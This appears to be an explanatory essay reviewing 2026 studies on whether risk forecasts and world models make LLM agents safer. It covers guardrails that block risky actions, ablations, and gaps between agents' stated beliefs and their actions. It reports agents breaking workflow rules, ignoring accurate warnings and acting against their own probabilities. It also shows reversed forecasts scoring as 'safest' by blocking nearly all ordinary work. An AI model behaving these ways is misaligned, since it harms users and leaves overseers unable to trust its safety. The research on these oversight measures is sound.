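Zhao and colleagues tested whether forecasts make agents safer. They ran four models in HarnessAudit, a set of digital workflows with rules about tools, data and who may receive information, and in IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. Each model worked without forecasts, with advisory forecasts that it could request and ignore, and with binding forecasts. In the binding condition, a guardrail blocked proposed actions it judged too risky, and the agent had to propose something else. The same model normally both acted and made the forecasts.

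These are the workflow results on scales from 0 to 100. The safety score measures how well the agent kept to the rules.

| Acting model | Safety: none | Advisory | Binding | Completion: none | Advisory | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
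| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Binding forecasts raised every model's safety score here, but often had drawbacks. GPT-5.6-Terra's safety score rose by 5.78 points, while its task completion score fell by 4.66. With the guardrail, the models also processed 6.3 times as much text per task. In the household tasks, the share of runs that finished the task with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash and fell for the other three models.

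Forecasts offered as advice had less effect. The agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of workflow runs and nearly always changed their next action after receiving one, but the recorded rate of corrections from an unsafe action to a safe one never exceeded 20%.

Some of the differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of confirmed safe success in the household tasks was 27.5% without the forecasting tool and 22.0% with it, but it never requested a forecast, so the forecasts can't have caused the drop. Qwen3.5-27B's workflow safety scores also ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three separate measurements without forecasts. I wouldn't read much into Gemini's gain of 2.7 points.

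### How good the forecasts were

Zhao and colleagues scored the forecasts themselves by giving seven models recorded runs and asking whether an action, or one up to five actions later, would break a rule, and which rule. They measured precision, recall and agreement on the violated rule. To measure agreement, they took every action that either the forecast or the record marked as a violation and calculated the share for which the two had at least one rule in common.

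Suppose 10 actions break a rule, and a model warns about 8 actions, 6 of them correctly. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. In total, 12 actions either drew a warning, broke a rule, or both. If the model named a correct rule for only 3 of its 6 hits, agreement is 3 out of 12, or 25%. Naming the right rule matters because an agent warned about the wrong one may fix the wrong thing.

Like Finley's tornado forecasts, these were often accurate overall but missed many of the risks. Recall and agreement also tended to fall after the first action, even where accuracy held steady, though a few models kept their recall fairly stable. Having a model predict the intermediate steps did not reliably fix these problems. At the sixth action, Qwen3.5-27B with the full rules had higher accuracy but lower recall when it predicted the intermediate steps than when it forecast the outcome directly.

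Part of this decline may come from how the test defines its targets. Each forecast concerns exactly one later action, so a model that predicts a data leak one action too early gets both a false alarm and a miss. The model also has to predict what the agent will do next, which is a different skill from predicting what an action causes.

### Feedback with its content removed

Zhao and colleagues then altered the binding forecasts. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score was 88.6, higher than with the real explanation, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. GLM-5.3-Flash showed the same pattern, while Gemini-3.7-Flash became less safe than with the real explanation.

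A safety gain therefore doesn't prove that the agent learned anything from the forecast's explanation. The forecasts may still have been useful, because this version kept the original yes-or-no verdict on each action, which the guardrail could use to block actions.

Two other versions changed the verdict. One reversed it, so the guardrail treated actions as safe if they were forecast to be risky, and vice versa. The second ran the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened.

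| Safety / completion | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Real forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Executed test | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The reversed forecasts produced the best safety scores in the table, presumably because they blocked most ordinary work and so left the agent few chances to break rules. Choosing forecasts by safety score alone would have meant choosing the reversed ones.

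The executed test shows how much a more accurate forecast of the immediate result could have helped. It raised Gemini's safety by 12.9 points over no forecast, and the real forecasts achieved about a fifth of that gain. The other two models were no safer with the executed test than with the forecasts, so better forecasts of the next step would probably have changed little for them.

One household run shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. The guardrail blocked an agent from pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip and recommended switching the strip off. The agent tried, but that strip couldn't be switched off in the simulator. The strip was still live when the agent proposed pouring again, but the forecaster put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured, and the run failed its safety check.

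### Agents that don't use accurate forecasts

The executed tests replaced the guardrail's forecasts. An agent can also make its own forecasts with a world model, which predicts an environment's next state from the present state and an action. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that read both text and images a simulator where they could try actions before taking them. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake and pushing boxes onto targets. The simulator was a copy of the actual environment, so inaccurate forecasts can't explain the results.

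Average success fell for six of the nine models, rose by one or two percentage points for two, and stayed the same for one. The models varied in how often they used the simulator, from 7% of cases to nearly 100%. Llama 4 Maverick used it almost every time, and its success fell from 35% to 27%. Forcing the models to simulate made results even worse. Qian and colleagues found agents going in loops, planning endlessly and misreading what they had simulated.

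The design may exaggerate the problem a little, because in the published procedure each simulated step counts toward the agent's step limit. An agent that simulates a lot therefore has fewer steps left to finish the task. GPT-5 also did much better on the frozen lake with the simulator (89%) than without it (77%). All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

To benefit from a forecast of a bad outcome, an agent must both understand it and be willing to stop. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), agents were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they should have held back. They were no better at holding back on tasks that required changing something than on tasks that only required looking up information.

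Forecasts can help more when the agent doesn't have to interpret them. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposed four actions at every step of ALFWorld, a text-based household game. A world model predicted each action's result, and a second network, the critic, estimated the chance of finishing the task from there. A program then took the action with the highest estimate.

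| How the program chose among the proposals | Games won |
|---|---|
| Most common proposal, no forecast | 56.9% |
| Forecasts from an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Forecasts from a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Real results from trying each action in a copy | 70.4% |

The trained world model achieved 9.5 of the 13.5 points available from real results, although many of its predictions were wrong. It was exactly right 99.7% of the time when the result followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% when the action revealed new objects. The critic ordered only 57% of pairs of actions correctly. But it got 11 of 12 right when one action had led to success in all three trials and the other in none, so most of its errors were on choices that mattered less.

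### Whether learning to predict helps an agent act

Developers train agents to predict the effects of their actions, hoping the agents will then act better. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that this training carries over to tasks with many steps and tools. But the training can change an agent in other ways, so improvement afterwards doesn't show that better predictions caused it.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, separated these effects by training copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with three different rewards. The first rewarded predictions that resembled the true next observation, the second rewarded predictions that resembled a real observation from a different situation, and the third was set by a coin flip. These are the ALFWorld results when the agent could see a list of permitted actions.

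| Training reward | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Wrong observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on wrong observations made the agent much worse at predicting but tripled its success rate. The coin-flip reward produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from the true observations. When the agent had to write its actions without a list, the true observations gave the worst result of the three rewards (9.0%, against 14.5% and 14.3%). All the trained agents considered more alternatives and repeated themselves less, which probably explains much of the improvement.

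Forecasts can still be useful in training. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues trained an agent to prefer the actions that the world model and critic had rated highest. Acting alone afterwards, it won 65.3% of games, up from 57.1%. Training on the most common proposals instead, with the same data and number of updates, gave 56.9%, so the content of the forecasts mattered. The result probably differs from that of the coin-flip study because these agents learned which action was better, while those in the coin-flip study learned only to describe what came next.

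### Acting on a stated probability

An agent that reports a 70% chance that its action will break billing may act as if the chance were 10%. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models for such gaps. The models gave probabilities for questions from Metaculus, then bet on the same questions at market odds. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own probability favored, and the GPT models often bet against that side in a majority of cases. Most of the models had correctly handled a similar bet on a fair coin, so they understood the task.

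The models saw the market's probability only when they bet, and they might reasonably have adjusted their estimates toward it. That would explain small bets, but not bets in the wrong direction. Pal and colleagues also checked whether models used a search tool when unsure, and whether they defended confident answers when a user challenged them. Across all the tests, the average correlation between calibration and consistent action was only 0.17. This estimate is very rough because it comes from seven models, but it gives no reason to assume that a well-calibrated agent will act on its probabilities.

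More recent models seem to do better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models for 16 judgments and decisions about each of 1,500 cases, 500 each from kidney disease, the social deduction game Werewolf, and social science experiments. Some instructions described the same probability threshold for acting in different ways. For example, acting above a probability of one third is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins two points or loses one. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds the paper shows, stayed close to the instructed threshold however it was described. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the threshold was described as a bet.

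A stated probability can also leave out information that affects the decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and for a medical decision in separate conversations. If the probability contained all the relevant information, also knowing the decision would not improve predictions of the true diagnosis. It did improve them, though only slightly for the strongest models.

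These were all single decisions, and long tasks may be harder. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models often failed to choose the most profitable action implied by their own beliefs, even when the prompt restated those beliefs. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,194 moves by a small model in a grid maze. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its goals from its moves, then calculated how much value it lost by not taking the best action given those beliefs. Reasoning before the move cut this loss from 0.467 to 0.268, although the estimated beliefs became less certain. These loss figures are uncertain because the estimated goals predicted only 45% of moves on new positions. In three cases, though, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

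### Judging forecasts only by decisions

If forecasts exist to improve decisions, one could skip the scores and measure only the decisions. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a good case for this in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* They trained shopping agents in a simulated store, where a world model judged whether each purchase met the customer's requirements. The training method compares eight attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If all eight fail but the world model marks them all as successes, every judgment is wrong, but the attempts still tie, so the agent learns the same thing as it would from correct judgments.

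Mao and colleagues then used seven predictors to choose which attempts to check in the real store. The predictors' accuracy ranged from 69% to 91%, but the more accurate ones didn't consistently find the errors that affected training most. A simple classifier based on word counts was right only 73.6% of the time but chose more useful checks than two versions of a neural network that were right about 90% of the time.

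I agree that a developer with one fixed decision to make should test forecasts on that decision. But most forecasts serve several decisions, and the renaming example shows that a forecaster can be good for one decision and bad for another. Scoring the probabilities separately helps somewhat when the options or costs change.

Decisions also provide less data than forecasts do. Suppose a new forecaster would reduce the rate of harmful actions from 1% to 0.5%. A team that assigns actions at random to the old forecaster or the new one would need about 4,700 actions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Both forecasters can give probabilities for the same actions, so the team can compare their scores without dividing the actions between them. It would still need many actions to learn much about rare harms.

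It's also impossible to tell from outcomes alone what went wrong. Qian and colleagues' agents gained little from an accurate simulator, and a developer who saw only their success rates might have spent months improving the simulator. The developer could find the fault by swapping in better forecasts and seeing what changes, but would have to score the forecasts to know which are better.

A good forecast score does not prove that a decision was good. A team should decide whether to use a guardrail based on its effect on outcomes, including work left unfinished, and use the forecast scores to find out what to fix.

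### Four conditions to compare

A test of whether forecasts help needs four conditions, in which the agent gets no forecast, an uninformative forecast, the real forecast, or the result of an executed test. Here is an invented example with 1,000 tasks in each condition.

| Condition | Tasks with harm | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 100 | 900 |
| Uninformative forecast | 80 | 780 |
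| Real forecast | 50 | 850 |
| Executed test | 30 | 880 |

The real forecasts prevented harm in 50 tasks. Uninformative forecasts prevented it in 20, just by interrupting the agent, so the content of the real forecasts accounts for only 30 of the 50. Perfect knowledge of each action's immediate result would have prevented harm in 20 more tasks. Better forecasts of immediate results can't be expected to prevent harm in the remaining 30 tasks, where the harm may come from delayed effects or from an agent that ignores what it learns.

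The uninformative forecast has to be convincing, and a good way to make one is to shuffle the real forecasts among the actions. The guardrail then issues as many warnings as before and blocks about as many actions, but the wrong ones. Neither of the two closest studies did this. Zhao and colleagues tried unrelated text, but left the real verdicts in place. They also tried reversed forecasts, but these changed how many actions the guardrail blocked. Gao and colleagues did not test uninformative forecasts, but they did test taking a single proposal from the agent, which is roughly equivalent to choosing by meaningless forecasts and won 54.4% of games.

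The acting model, the tasks and the limit on real steps should be the same in all four conditions. Repeating each condition several times would also help, because GPT-5.6-Terra's results changed by more than five points when it could request forecasts but never did.
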